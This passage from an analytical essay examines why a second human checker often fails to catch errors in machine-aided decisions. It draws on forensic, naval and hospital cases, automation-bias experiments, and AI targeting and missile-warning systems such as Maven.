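Fingerprint examiners can confirm one another's mistakes even though they can inspect the raw evidence themselves and seldom have to decide in seconds. After the attacks on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish authorities sent the FBI digital images of partial fingerprints from plastic bags that had contained detonator caps. According to the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case*, a computer compared the images with millions of prints on file and produced a short list of possible matches. A trained examiner then had to decide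 whether any was a true match.

According to *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (CounterPunch, 2006), an opinion magazine article, the list contained 20 candidates, and the examiner picked the fourth. He was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, whose prints were on file because he had served in the Army. The examiner gave his conclusion to two colleagues, who confirmed it. *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006) reports that the authorities arrested Mayfield on 6 May and secretly held him as a material witness.

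On CounterPunch's account, the two colleagues made primed checks, and they compared the same two prints as the first examiner.

The computer search had also made a likeness weaker evidence. Suppose one print in a million looks enough like the Madrid print to mislead an examiner. If the police arrest a suspect for other reasons and his print looks like the one from the bag, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But a computer that searches ten million prints would probably find about ten such lookalikes and put them at the top of the list it gives the examiner. A second and a third examiner can confirm that the resemblance is real, but their agreement does not make a coincidence any less likely.

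These numbers are only an illustration, and the Madrid print did contain signs of the error. Dearborn Schools' *Case Study Brandon Mayfield* (2015), a handout for pupils, quotes a review committee that found that poor images were not to blame and that the differences between the prints were "easily observed" in a detailed analysis. The committee thought the computer's suggestion and the pressure of a famous case had probably influenced the first examiner. This would be automation bias leading to a commission error, since the contrary evidence was in front of him.

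A school handout is a weak source for such a finding, but the FBI Laboratory's response also supports it. The laboratory promised to introduce blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer, and to mix in decoy prints that do not match. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Justice Department's inspector general expected these reforms to help but found that some of the laboratory's other changes did not fully address the causes of the error.

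The correction came from outside the laboratory, when Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian named Daoud. The FBI then examined Daoud's fingerprints, withdrew its identification of Mayfield and apologised to him and his family. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The Spanish match gave the examiners another candidate to compare with the print, which further checks of Mayfield's fingerprints could not have done.

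### Correct data and a wrong account aboard the Vincennes

The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, even though the ship's Aegis radar system had recorded correct data. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Crew That Downed Iran Airliner Returns* recounts from the Pentagon's report that the crew, working from Aegis, concluded that the plane was descending at the speed of a fighter.

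Part of the confusion may have come from a track number. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots was true of the jet but not of the airliner. Everyone who heard it got the same false information about the airliner, although the radar was tracking both aircraft correctly.

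*The Vicennes incident*, a paper based on the Navy's unclassified data, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation, but it cannot be the full explanation. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired. The captain already had permission to fire by then, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

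The frigate Sides could have given a second opinion. Its radar showed the aircraft climbing gradually, and it had detected no electronic emissions from an F-14 fighter. The frigate's captain, Carlson, decided the contact was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information. According to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, radar on a second frigate, the Montgomery, also showed the aircraft level or climbing.

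Defence officials stressed that the cruiser's radar was much more accurate than those of the frigates, so Carlson's assumption was sensible as far as the equipment went. But a less accurate radar on another ship could still tell a climb from a descent, and its readings did not depend on what people aboard the Vincennes were telling one another. Carlson reached the right answer from independent evidence, but his check failed because he trusted the cruiser's better equipment too much to report what he had found.

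### What accident files leave out

Files like these are good for learning how an error gets past a second person, because they contain tapes, equipment tests and sworn testimony, and can reveal details nobody would have thought to ask about, such as a reassigned track number. They are almost useless for estimating how often a second person fails.

Suppose second checkers catch 990 of every 1,000 mistakes. Investigators will look into some of the ten that get through, and in all of those cases the second check will have failed. The same would be true if checkers caught only 500, though there would be more cases. To estimate the failure rate, someone would also have to count the mistakes that checkers caught, and an organisation has little reason to hold an inquiry when a check prevents a mistaken shot.

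The intercept that the officer aboard the AWACS stopped in April 1994 is a rare recorded case of a second check that worked. GAO described it in detail only because a fatal shooting followed a week later, and the accident board had not learned of the order that resulted from it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that crews had flown more than 50,000 hours in the operation without a major accident, but nobody recorded how many times in those hours a wingman had talked his leader out of a mistake.

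Serious accidents also have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of the second check. An official familiar with the Black Hawk investigation counted over 130 separate mistakes. Witnesses may have reasons to shape their accounts. The wingman's explanation of "Tally two" was relevant to whether he had neglected a duty, and the lead pilot testified at the wingman's hearing under a grant of immunity.

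### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals are a better source of error rates because nurses give thousands of doses and an observer can record all of them, including those given correctly. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check protects patients more or less well depending on how the second nurse does it.

Suppose a doctor orders 50 milligrams of a liquid drug that contains 20 milligrams per millilitre. The correct volume is 2.5 millilitres. In an *independent check*, the second nurse reads the order, works out the volume and only then compares her answer with her colleague's. In a *primed check*, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Fifty milligrams, that's two and a half, isn't it?" The second nurse may still work out the volume, but she can also agree without doing so.

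Even an independent check in this sense is independent only of the other nurse. If the doctor wrote 50 milligrams but meant 5, two nurses who calculate separately will both arrive at 2.5 millilitres, which is ten times too much. To catch the error, one of them would need other information, such as the usual dose for a child of that weight. The hospital definition therefore counts a check as independent even when both people rely on the same information. Two officers who read the same display in separate rooms would meet that definition.

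Westbrook and her colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. They wanted to know whether double-checking was associated with fewer or less serious errors. They had found little evidence on this, although children's hospitals had used the practice for decades.

Nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, so compliance figures alone would not have revealed that the checks were rarely independent. According to the study's conclusions, reprinted in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*, primed checks were very common and did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse working alone.

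The lack of benefit has at least two possible explanations. The second nurse may have caught almost nothing, which corresponds to an error correlation close to 1 in the earlier formula. Or she may have caught some errors while the first nurse made more of them, through the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. Comparing final error rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because either would leave the patient with about as many errors as before.

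Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. When primed, the checks made no measurable difference, and nurses could have spent that time on other work that protects patients.

When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a summary of the study. A nurse who asks for a check because something worries her may get more attention from her colleague than one who is completing a routine. But careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway. The study did not assign checks at random, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence about how well independent checks work, because it included so few of them.

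*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in the review had not defined an independent check or had not investigated whether staff carried one out. A study that mixes independent and primed checks could easily miss a real benefit of the independent ones.

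The intensive-care study reported a more favourable result. Of 260 prescriptions that staff had double-checked, 11 had missed doses, and the study puts the reduction in risk at 30%. If that is a simple comparison of rates, about 6% of prescriptions without a double check had missed doses, which would be about 16 in 260. The difference between 11 and 16 could well be luck. A second person is still plausibly useful here, because a missed dose leaves a gap on the chart that she can see without the first nurse's help.

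Sometimes the second check hardly takes place. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% completed. Each of the other steps had a completion rate below 30%. People may behave differently in a simulation than on a ward, but the result suggests that a signature shouldn't be taken as proof of a check.

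Checking fewer medicines may leave staff with more attention for each one. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that double checks during preparation detected errors better when staff reserved them for high-alert drugs than when they double-checked everything. The units differed in other ways too, so the policy may not have caused the difference. The survey also cites advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to use independent double checks selectively, so that they do not become a ritual.

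The choice of the second person may also matter. In the opioid simulation, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy. Two nurses would therefore be more likely to overlook an allergy than a nurse and a doctor. The simulation did not compare such pairs, so the size of any advantage is unknown, and there would be none if the doctor simply accepted the nurse's word.

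## Experiments with two people and one machine aid

Experimenters can decide when a machine aid will be wrong and count how many people follow it. Observers on a hospital ward cannot do this, and accident investigators arrive only after something has failed. Experimenters can also give pairs and individuals the same task and compare their errors. But most of their subjects have been students or paid online volunteers.

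### What an aid does to one person

*Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, began with people working alone. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always right.

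The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to report six of them, and in six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Skitka describes the aid as 94% reliable both in reporting events and in its instructions.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None to follow |
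| Correct responses where the aid was right, out of 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped overall, but students who had it missed 41% of the events it failed to report, although the gauges and map were on the same screen. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The aid did not improve their tracking with the joystick or make the work feel easier, so it does not seem to have freed much attention for checking.

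On average, these students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, well below the true figure. They over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so telling people how often a machine fails may not be enough to make them check it.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). However, they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

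These results give measured values for the earlier model of two people reading one picture. The aid was wrong on 12% of events. Students using the aid erred on 53% of those events and on 5.6% of the rest. Two such students working separately would both err on about 3.7% of all events, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent, which is an error correlation of about 0.24. More than 90% of the joint errors would fall on the 12 events where the aid was wrong.

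For two students without the aid, the same calculation gives joint errors on about 3.0% of events. The aid cut a single student's error rate by nearly a third, from 16.3% to 11.3%, but would not have made joint errors any rarer. The calculation is rough because it treats the events in each group as equally hard, and because Skitka's scoring was more lenient on the six unreported events, where even pressing the wrong button counted as noticing. But it suggests that an aid can reduce each officer's errors without reducing the errors they make together.

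### Pairs against individuals

Skitka then tested real pairs. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. Each crew or individual flew four flights with the aid, which again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, in place of a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties.

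The experimenters also varied the training. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews and individuals, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

Across the whole experiment, crews and individuals missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. Skitka et al. (2000) also conclude in the journal article *Automation bias and errors* that crews and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

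Skitka published only combined averages for crews and individuals, but they allow a rough test of how much a second person could have helped. If a crew followed a wrong instruction only when both members would have followed it alone, and their errors were independent, individuals would have had to follow about 3.9 wrong instructions and crews about 2.6 to produce the combined average of 3.25. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment would very probably have detected that gap, but it could easily have missed a gap of half an instruction. The result therefore rules out anything close to the full benefit of independence, but a small benefit remains possible.

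Training had a clearer effect, though only on commission errors:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The students who had learned about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. The order to check did not have a significant effect by itself, and neither did the word "Verify" on the screen. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

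No form of training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that seeing an instruction on the screen reminds a trained person to check it, but nothing reminds them to look for an event that the aid fails to report. To catch such an event, someone has to keep checking the gauges even when the aid reports nothing. A co-pilot could in principle do this for the pilot, but the co-pilots in this experiment were occupied with arithmetic.

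In the experiment, unlike under a two-person rule, the pilot could press a button without the co-pilot's consent, so the co-pilot had to notice the error and speak up in time. This is closer to the position of the wingman over Iraq than to that of a missile officer whose key is needed for a launch. A co-pilot who had to approve each press might have looked at the gauges more often, or might have approved whatever the aid indicated.

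NASA Ames ran a parallel simulation with pilots. Skitka reports that automation bias was a problem for these crews too, so flying experience evidently did not remove it. Because the simulation tested only two-person crews, it could not show whether they made fewer errors than solo pilots would have.

### Partners who check less

A second person may fail to help because both people believe the same wrong message, or because each checks less when someone else is there. Skitka thought the second effect might appear. In earlier research by Harkins and Szymanski, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone at spotting brief flashes on a screen. Psychologists call this reduced effort in groups *social loafing*, and it is the same as the shirking Sagan feared among guards.

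Error counts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, as was also true for the nurses who double-checked medicines. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey note that the experiment by Skitka et al. did not directly measure how much each person monitored the system, so they counted the checks.

The 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated control room of a chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Software reported the state of a reaction chamber 144 times and proposed what to do about it. Participants could verify each report by opening two readings of the raw data, but this took time away from two other tasks, ordering chemicals and changing coolant. Some participants worked alone. The rest believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same reports, and that the experimenters would judge only the team's result.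 Partners could not talk or see each other's screens.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports (78%), while people with a partner checked about 85 (59%). This drop of 19 percentage points is slightly larger than the 15 points that Sagan assumed for each added guard. People with a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

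On average, at least one partner checked 125 of the reports, which was not significantly more than the 112 that one person checked alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. However, the average number of reports that nobody checked fell from 32 to 19, and an experiment with so few pairs could easily fail to confirm a real improvement of that size. If both partners had worked as hard as people working alone, and had skipped reports independently, only about seven would have gone unchecked. On these averages, loafing removed roughly half of the possible benefit.

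The partners also showed no sign of tending to skip the same reports. If each had skipped 41% of them independently, both would have skipped about 25 of the same reports, but they skipped only 19 in common. This suggests that lapses of attention may be fairly independent even when two people do identical work. But the software never made a mistake in this experiment, so the experiment didn't test whether both partners would believe a false report.

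*Redundant Automation Monitoring* followed in 2018 with two experiments in which the automation did fail. It reports that people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. The two partners together found no more failures than one person alone.

Other partners expected individual feedback from the experimenters afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and as a team they did better than one person. Both groups of partners did the same work, so the difference came from what each person expected to happen afterwards. A two-person rule that records only the pair's joint decision resembles the condition in which partners loafed, because nobody can later tell which officer looked at the evidence.

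### Groups that had to agree

Unlike the crew experiments, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) required participants to obtain a partner's agreement. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Each participant saw eight facts about the defendant, such as age and previous crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used for this purpose.

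Participants first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcomes. COMPAS was right in only five, which gave them good reason to be wary of it. They then judged six more cases, either alone or in a group that discussed each case in a chat room until everyone chose the same answer. Chiang and colleagues meant the groups to have three members, but some people dropped out, leaving 49 groups of three and 43 of two. Another 93 people worked alone. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

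| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of individuals, because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases, so the gains from following correct predictions and the losses from following wrong ones nearly cancelled. With a program that was right 94% of the time, the same shift would have raised groups' average accuracy about 11 percentage points above that of individuals, but groups would still have been more likely to accept a false prediction. An armed force that judged its pairs by average accuracy could therefore miss this weakness, which is the one that matters most in a false alarm.

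The chat logs suggest how this happened. Some groups opened the discussion with the program's answer, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to break a tie, as when one participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Tie-breaking of this kind could explain most of the difference. Suppose each group member was as likely as an individual to accept a prediction, groups of three took a majority vote, and divided pairs always went with the program. Groups would then have followed 65% of the wrong predictions and 77% of the right ones, very close to the actual figures. The match does not prove the groups decided this way, and some never mentioned the program. But the calculation shows that a group can rely on a machine more than its members would alone, even if none of them comes to trust it more.

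The groups in this experiment had to settle on an answer, but under a strict two-person rule the act does not go ahead unless both people consent. If two people from the experiment had judged separately, and each had accepted a wrong prediction 53% of the time, both would have accepted it about 28% of the time, compared with 68% for the groups. Two officers would lose this protection if they used the machine to settle their disagreements, and might lose much of it if their superiors expected them to keep talking until they agreed.

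Discussion had some benefits. Members of groups that correctly rejected a wrong prediction were more confident than individuals who correctly rejected one (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). This could help an officer who has to tell a superior that the computer is wrong. Groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently also followed the program less often than like-minded groups. But they were no more accurate, so they must have rejected good predictions as well as bad ones.

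The two conditions were not perfectly comparable. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 had been meant for a group that never formed, and inactive members left some groups early. The difference in reliance is probably too large for these problems to explain.

### Second opinions that did not pass through the machine

In Chiang's chat room, everyone in a group had seen the same prediction before the discussion began. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested opinions from people who had not seen the machine's answer. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave them its answer for each review and was right on 15 of the 20.

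In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw the judgment of another worker, who had read the same review without the AI's help. Lu and colleagues chose these workers in advance so that they agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the condition.

A second opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, especially when the other worker often disagreed with the AI. In the groups judging defendants, by contrast, adding people increased reliance on the AI. The most obvious difference is that the second opinions here came from people with independent grounds for their views. Participants here also made the final decision alone, so they had no tie to break.

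Participants rejected the AI's answers more often both when they were wrong and when they were right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The effect on wrong answers was about twice as large, relative to the normal variation between decisions. But right answers were three times as common, so the smaller effect on them was enough to offset the gain.

Some of the second opinions were also poor. The AI got five of the 20 reviews wrong, so a worker who agreed with it on only six could be right on at most those six and the five it got wrong, or 11 in total. A second officer who knows little about the subject could likewise make a colleague doubt good and bad warnings alike. The grounds for a second opinion need to be reasonably accurate, as well as independent of the machine, to improve a decision.

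In another experiment, with 516 participants, the experimenters told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The effects were similar whatever source the experimenters named. People seem to have responded to the disagreement itself, so labeling two displays as separate systems could influence an officer even if both use the same data.

In their last experiment, Lu and colleagues let some of the 336 participants decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong answers than comparable participants who never saw a second opinion, and they did not reject more right ones. This happened only when the other workers agreed with the AI relatively often. As with the hospital finding that voluntary double checks went with fewer errors, the people who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with. An officer also has to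 feel some doubt before asking, and he may feel none if the false picture is convincing.

### From students to officers

In all of these experiments, adding a person to a machine aid gave much less protection than it would have if their errors were independent. The size of the shortfall in a command post is harder to estimate, because conditions there differ from those in the experiments, and some of the differences would increase the protection while others would reduce it.

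Trained officers have much more to lose than a student earning course credit or a volunteer earning 40 cents. High stakes may make them check more carefully, and the duty officers at NORAD did compare the displays with sensor data within minutes. But the pilots over Iraq also knew that lives were at stake, and their check lasted a few seconds. Little direct evidence exists on how professionals share the checking. Jarvis, in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eye movements of 17 working Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. He notes that very little research has examined how crews, as opposed to individual pilots, monitor their instruments.

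Skitka's aid also failed often, on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour, so the students had regular reminders that it was unreliable. An officer might work for years without seeing a false picture that looks real, and may therefore check less, so the experiments could understate automation bias. However, a warning of nuclear attack is extraordinary and would draw more attention than a gauge that repeatedly moves into the red. The results probably apply best to work with a steady stream of machine reports, such as a Patriot crew watching friendly aircraft or staff approving one proposed target after another.

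Another difference is that all the experiments gave people something besides the machine's answer to judge by, such as gauges that were always right, raw data, facts about a defendant or the text of a review. Even so, Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions. Officers who have only the machine's summary would clearly be worse off, because they would have no such evidence to check it against.

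These experiments provide the least evidence on the error correlation, the quantity that matters most for a two-person rule. Calculating it requires a separate answer from each person on the same occasions, including some when the machine is wrong. Skitka's crews pressed one set of buttons, and Chiang's groups gave one answer per case. Cymek and colleagues recorded each partner separately, but their software never failed. The 0.24 from Skitka's first experiment is an estimate for people who never met, so it leaves out any influence partners might have on each other.

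Measuring the correlation between the officers' errors at realistic error rates would take a lot of data. If each officer were wrong 1% of the time and the correlation were 0.1, both would be wrong about once in 900 trials, so seeing ten joint errors would take about 9,000 trials. Planting false pictures in exercises and having both officers record an answer before they speak to each other is more practical. This would directly measure how often two trained people accept the same false picture. The officers might be more suspicious in an exercise than on an ordinary shift, so the measured rate would probably be a lower limit.

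## AI-produced warning and targeting pictures in armed forces today

Armed forces already use AI widely for targeting. American officers who choose targets now often start from a picture that software has assembled from more sources than they could read. In nuclear warning, most known projects are still in development or only proposed, and governments publish little about them.

### Targeting systems in service

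The largest of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to label objects in drone video and now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, radars and intercepted signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it draws yellow outlines around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and proposes a weapon for each target. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk by the time that article appeared, so Maven may use a different model now.

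Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that in March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which secures long-term funding, by the end of September. The US Coast Guard also plans to adopt Maven (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

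The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). One system is easier to learn and maintain than ten, but two officers using different systems might have noticed that the systems disagreed, as officers at American command posts did in June 1980. Losing that check matters less if the old systems all drew on the same databases.

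The pace of targeting leaves little time for checking. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran in 2026, or about one every four minutes. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said the system could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. One Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell of 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If those 20 people worked in pairs and reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, each pair would have 36 seconds per recommendation. The two figures come from different settings and 1,000 is a maximum, so real reviews probably take longer.

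NATO ordered its own version in March 2025 and declared it fully operational shortly before its Ankara summit in 2026. In a war with Russia, NATO would use the system both to build its common picture and to select its targets, the head of Palantir's British arm said, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*. "Fully operational" overstates the system's maturity. The Bulgarian news article *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина* explains that NATO has cleared it to run on its secret network, which does not mean that it has all its data feeds and trained staff. The system's outputs are proposals that commanders may reject, and Palantir insists that people select and approve every target.

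The most detailed allegations about how people approve such proposals concern Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing intelligence officers, alleged that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

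These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, since an army can require an independent examination that busy officers then skip. If the allegation is true, a second officer would have caught almost no further mistakes, because two people who check only that a target is male will both approve nearly every man the system marked by mistake.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which reported the account of officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Other counts of the dead range from 168 to nearly 200.

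The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main American target database still listed it as military. Satellite images showed separating walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

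The entry went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. A proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Any reviewer who relied on its picture would have seen a Revolutionary Guard facility, whatever his speciality, so one person with a recent photograph might have protected the children better than all of these reviewers.

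Preparing target lists used to take hours, but by the start of this campaign it took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why. This looks like an omission error caused by automation bias, in which people took the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

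Review by a civilian-harm specialist or target vetting might have brought in other information. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. In target vetting, which American doctrine describes but makes optional, officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is. Central Command reportedly vetted targets before the war, so the vetting either left out the school or failed to catch the error.

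None of this shows that AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. Former military officials blamed the people who had supplied stale data, and the same entry could have misled staff working from paper files. The accounts also come from anonymous officials, who may find it easier to blame software than colleagues, while Palantir has large contracts to protect. Maven probably changed how long anyone looked at the entry, and how far people assumed that something else had checked it.

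### Missile warning and nuclear command

American early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help them. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or recognise the unusual readings of a faulty sensor, an ability that would have been valuable in 1980.

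In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. If a filter of this kind removed 90% of false tracks and 1% of real ones, a real track would be 9.9 times as likely as a false one to stay on the screen, which would help both officers. But if the filter removed a real missile, both would see an empty screen and have nothing to question.

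A more ambitious system is still only proposed. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, sought bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), it would combine video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The unit wants results within five seconds, preferably two. The alerts could go to analysts or straight into automated workflows.

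ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* reports that the unit also wants high-confidence notifications when the data are degraded. This is reasonable if other sensors make up for the loss. If they do not, the software can report high confidence only by assuming what the missing data would have shown, and the officer cannot tell this from the confidence score.

Officers can easily misread a confidence score, even one that was accurate in testing. Suppose engineers tune the software on equal numbers of real and false attacks, and 95% of the alerts that score 95% in testing are real. Such an alert is 19 times as probable in a real attack as in a false one. If the odds of an attack beforehand are one in a million, the alert raises them to 19 in a million, or about 0.002%. Two officers who both read "95%" as the chance that missiles are coming would make the same mistake,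 and each would be reassured by the other's agreement.

It is hard to establish how far AI has entered nuclear command itself. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, told its annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and integrating AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. He named both in one list of projects, which does not show that AI will produce nuclear warnings. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, though progress continues on work such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, describes AI as starting to creep into command and early warning, which could also be accurate.

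The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the greater danger lies earlier, in systems that predict a launch so that commanders can prevent it. The article is a polemic, but predictions are especially hard to check independently. Dual phenomenology cannot test them, because warning satellites and radars cannot detect a missile that has not left the ground. An officer who doubted a prediction would need other intelligence about the enemy's preparations, and the software may already have used that intelligence to make its prediction.

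An Army general expects AI to analyse the data for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the American homeland, but to hand certain decisions back to a person at set points, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*. Like a Patriot operator, that person would see the data only after software had interpreted it.

### One track, from sensor to sentence

A fused picture can lose evidence even when all the software works. In a hypothetical example, a radar picks up something moving along a road at night, and a drone camera records a warm shape nearby. An informant reports a missile launcher in the district, and a second intelligence agency passes on the same informant's story as its own report.

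In the first step, *detection*, the software compares each signal with a threshold and shows those that exceed it as dots on a map. The officer no longer sees the raw signal, so he cannot tell a strong radar return from one that barely exceeded the threshold. He also does not see signals just below it, such as a faint return from a second vehicle that would have suggested a civilian convoy.

In the next step, *matching*, the software decides which reports concern the same object. The radar reports the vehicle 300 metres from where the camera does. The software treats this as measurement error and draws one dot between the two positions. It may well be right, but the officer can no longer see that the sensors disagreed, which was his only hint that there might be two vehicles.

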